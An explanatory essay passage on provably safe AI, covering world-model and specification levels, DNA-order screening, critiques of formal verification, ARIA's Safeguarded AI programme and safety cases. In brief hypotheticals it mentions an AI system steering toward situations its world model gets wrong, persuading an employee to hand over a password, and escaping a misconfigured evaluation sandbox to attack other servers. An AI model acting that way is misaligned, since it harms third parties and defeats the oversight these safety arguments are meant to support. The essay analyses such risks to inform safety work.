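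Besides the eleven levels for verifiers, the framework ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below applies the ranking to a machine that makes DNA to order.

| Level | World model | For a DNA synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A network trained to label orders "safe" or "unsafe" |
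| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts how a sequence would affect a patient |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes mechanisms of infection and should give weight to the known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Virologists check every mechanism in the model |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A proof that links the model of infection to the underlying chemistry |
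| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list |

Level 5 provides the most certainty but suits few claims. A property that must hold whatever the world is like is usually a property of the output alone, which an output checker can enforce.

Specifications can be graded on a scale from 0 to 7. Level 3 consists of handwritten formal rules for limited properties, and the list of email addresses in the BEAVER experiments probably belongs there. Level 4 specifications are logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts, much as BEAVER relied on a classifier to recognise toxic language. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people want in every context.

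Between these extremes, engineers often replace a concept such as harm with something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. A specification that works for a weak system may therefore fail for a more capable one. They also require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards.

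One argument for separate world models is that a model of a domain can be much simpler than a system that acts in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. It may be easier to write down how a domain works than to understand a network that performs well in it, though Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an open empirical question for each domain.

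### Screening DNA orders

One of their examples is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which researchers need for medicine but somebody could use to build a pathogen. The specification requires the AI to refuse sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxic chemicals and to accept those that could benefit health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. For each order, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

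Let h(s) be the true probability that making the sequence s leads to serious harm, and let τ be the limit. The program computes an upper bound U(s) from the world model and makes the sequence only if U(s) ≤ τ. Proving that it follows this rule for every possible sequence is easy, because the rule is a single comparison. The safety claim is that h(s) ≤ τ for every sequence the machine makes, and this follows if

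h(s) ≤ U(s) whenever U(s) ≤ τ.

The safety claim depends almost entirely on this inequality, which is a claim about biology and human behaviour that work on the program cannot establish. Suppose that 100 out of a million orders are dangerous and that the model underestimates the danger of five of them enough to let them through. The machine makes all five, even though the proof about its program is correct. An attacker could also redesign a known pathogen until U(s) falls below the limit, so a low error rate on ordinary orders gives little protection.

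The designers can make U safer by assigning a high risk to anything they don't understand, but the machine then rejects useful orders. If 30% of harmless orders contain a stretch of DNA with an unknown function, it rejects about 300,000 of the million. Supporters of the programme have sketched a less drastic test for viruses, which is to show that none of the proteins a sequence encodes can get the virus into a human cell. This avoids modelling the whole body, but it would still reject some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it would miss a toxin that damages cells from outside.

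The true risk also depends on facts that the sequence does not contain. A customer can split a dangerous genome into fragments that look harmless and order them from several suppliers. A world model that considers one sequence at a time leaves this out, so every proof could be correct and the customer could still assemble the pathogen.

A much weaker version is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proving a machine cannot make certain pathogens requires no complex specification or world model. The designers need a list of sequences and an exact rule for what counts as a match. The guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list.

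In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher, attacked the stronger version, using a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that synthesis machines should have to prove the DNA they make is safe for humans. He compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and said that about 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the point, acknowledging that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from observation.

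### Whether a model can cover the real world

Critics have generalised this objection. Chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and nobody can measure the starting state of a body or a city precisely enough to calculate what it will do. They argue that a proof about such a system is at best an approximation that holds for a short time.

Supporters reply that a world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the real outcome lies within the range it allows. For example, the barrier certificate for the system that moves to x/2 + d holds for every push d between −0.4 and 0.4, so nobody has to predict the pushes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, with a model that lists a set of possible behaviours for each person and a verifier that checks the specification against all of them. The world model then determines which strategies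 the guarantee covers. If the set is too small, as in the cruise-control benchmark where the car in front only ever brakes gently, the proof is valid but does not cover real drivers who brake harder.

The guarantee can also allow for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 98% for 20 steps but 37% for 1,000. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and requiring a new verification before it continues.

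The formula is correct, but it needs a value for ε. An estimate from past data describes ordinary conditions, and it can be badly wrong if an attacker, or the AI system itself, steers towards situations that the model gets wrong. Omohundro acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, his 2024 essay with Goldhaber. Mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, he says, but an adversary who tampers with the beams' manufacture invalidates those models. He concludes that formal models must include the weaknesses of their assumptions.

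In most memory chips, a program that reads one row of cells in certain patterns can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. A proof that a program protects a secret key normally assumes that memory keeps its contents, so the attack can expose the key without contradicting any step of the proof. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. That would close this gap, but it also shows that a model may have to include the physics of the hardware when the opponent is capable.

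Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not follow, because a system carrying out a plan only has to predict one route to its goal and can correct its mistakes along the way. A safety proof has to cover every harmful route in advance, including unintended side effects.

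Their remaining argument is stronger. Every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model states those beliefs explicitly. Regulators can then dispute them, and a monitor can compare them with what happens in operation and switch to a fallback if they prove wrong. Such monitoring helps if it can detect the error before the harm occurs. That is plausible for a power grid whose voltage starts to drift, but less so for a virus that causes its first illness weeks after delivery.

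Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because developers must still convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and arguing directly why each would or would not arise.

According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and wide safety margins, without exact knowledge of every beam. But they could learn from many collapses, and ordinary traffic is not directed at the weakest beam. The precedent is therefore most convincing for physical systems with familiar loads and no intelligent opponent.

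### Useful bounds and specifications

Hatfield-Dodds supports the research in the 2024 framework paper as one approach among several, although he declined an offer to co-author the paper. He is not hostile to formal methods, and he maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to search automatically for inputs that break a program.

His first complaint, a technical one, is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to prove anything useful about its weights. Omohundro answers that they don't have to. The large model should write a program or a small controller for the task, together with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, and should take no action in a dangerous setting without such a proof. This is the same approach as the output checker, so the size of the model no longer matters.

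The disagreement is then about usefulness. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest, and people will want to use AI for those tasks anyway. He also doubts that an AI which only produces tools will stay that way, because somebody can turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and passing the answer to a robot.

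Specifications are harder to defend than bounds. In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay, Hatfield-Dodds sets the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Software raises the same difficulty. An AI agent might send another company's database a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this can't happen, the verifier would need the code of every system the agent can reach.

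Supporters have two good answers for narrow applications. First, a requirement can be easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car never touches a person" can be written in terms of positions. Second, one can verify the target of an attack instead of the agent. Goldhaber and Omohundro want AI to replace vulnerable software and hardware with versions that provably resist stated classes of attack. A company that does this for its own database has the complete code and does not need to know who will send requests.

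Neither answer covers harm that requires no technical weakness, such as when an AI system persuades an employee to hand over a password. A proof about the database would have to treat that employee's requests as legitimate. The critics' case is strongest for natural language and human psychology, and some supporters accept that the approach does not suit chatbots.

### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet that nobody would attempt the project or that it would fail. One of the framework's supporters accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

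Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified lock design, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys that resist picking. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it, and they may study the plans beforehand. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail. If the outcome is unclear or nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

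A lock is a small test of each part of the framework. The world model has to describe how metal parts move and bend. The specification has to define picking, and a commenter asked whether that would include using a key-shaped device with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro suggested designing the lock to make the proof easier. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the key's pattern and check it, which lets a picker feel for the right position. If a separate mechanism does the checking, a picker can learn nothing about the correct key through the keyhole.

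The person who took the bet later put his probability of success below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was recommending the projects, not predicting them. With less than three months to the first deadline, there is no public sign of a verified lock. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether the lock is possible.

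Several of the other disagreements are also empirical. Researchers can measure how often AI systems produce correct proofs, how much performance drops when a verified program replaces a network, and how many harmless orders a conservative DNA screen rejects. They can also test a world model's predictions against new observations, though no finite number of successes proves that the model covers everything. Experiments will not settle how much risk is acceptable or whether a borderline case counts as harm, because these are questions of value.

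### Work since 2024

The largest public attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under its original plan, Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow in which a "gatekeeper" checks the actions of a powerful AI against a world model and a specification.

In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped selecting a team for the second phase of that work. Dalrymple had come to think that the agency would probably select nobody. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than before, because he now expected ordinary progress in frontier AI to deliver many of the required capabilities soon. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now marks Technical Area 2 as cancelled.

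The new plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, moves the £18 million once meant for training AI models to mathematical tools for modelling and proof. Besides a technical reason, it gives the political reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA had expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, but the updated programme concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role.

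Both sides can find support in this. Supporters predicted that AI would make formal work take much less effort, and ARIA changed its plans partly because that seemed to be happening faster than expected. But the programme dropped its most ambitious component before anyone had demonstrated it, and even the critics expect proofs to work in domains like cybersecurity. The cancellation does not show that a gatekeeper is impossible.

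The clearest progress is in verified software. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, November 2025) reported results for "vericoding", in which an AI system writes a program and a formal proof that it is correct. Vericoding succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's team has begun to apply the method to the messaging app Signal.

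These figures support the claim that proofs are becoming easy to produce. They don't measure whether the specifications were right, and a verified messaging app can still deliver a fraudulent message. Tegmark also conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, a larger share of what they have learned can be extracted into code. If so, verified programs would lose less performance relative to networks over time, but Hatfield-Dodds expects the opposite.

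### Safety cases

Developers of frontier AI models have so far relied mainly on testing, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They combine this with precautions that depend on a model's capabilities. Under Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, for example, a model that substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse requires stricter measures than one that shows only early signs of dangerous abilities. Testing can reveal a danger, but passing the tests does not establish an upper limit on the risk.

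A safety case is a more systematic alternative. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be required to provide one, with quantitative guarantees, before they deploy a sufficiently dangerous system. The evidence can include theorems, test results and records of past operation, and whoever writes the argument has to explain how they combine.

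Suppose a developer uses two filters to catch requests for help with weapons, and tests show that each misses one such request in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request only once in a million. If the developer trained both on the same examples, the filters may miss the same requests, and the combined rate could be as high as one in a thousand. A reviewer should therefore look first for evidence that the errors are independent, which a proof about either filter alone would not provide.

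Safety arguments also often take isolation for granted. A developer might test an agent's hacking skills in an environment that is meant to be sealed, but a configuration error could leave a route to the internet, and the agent could attack another company's servers. A theorem that the agent causes no harm inside a sealed environment could be correct and still not protect that company. A safety case that relies on the seal needs separate evidence that it holds, such as repeated attempts by another team to reach the internet from inside. It also needs a mechanism that stops the evaluation as soon as any connection succeeds.
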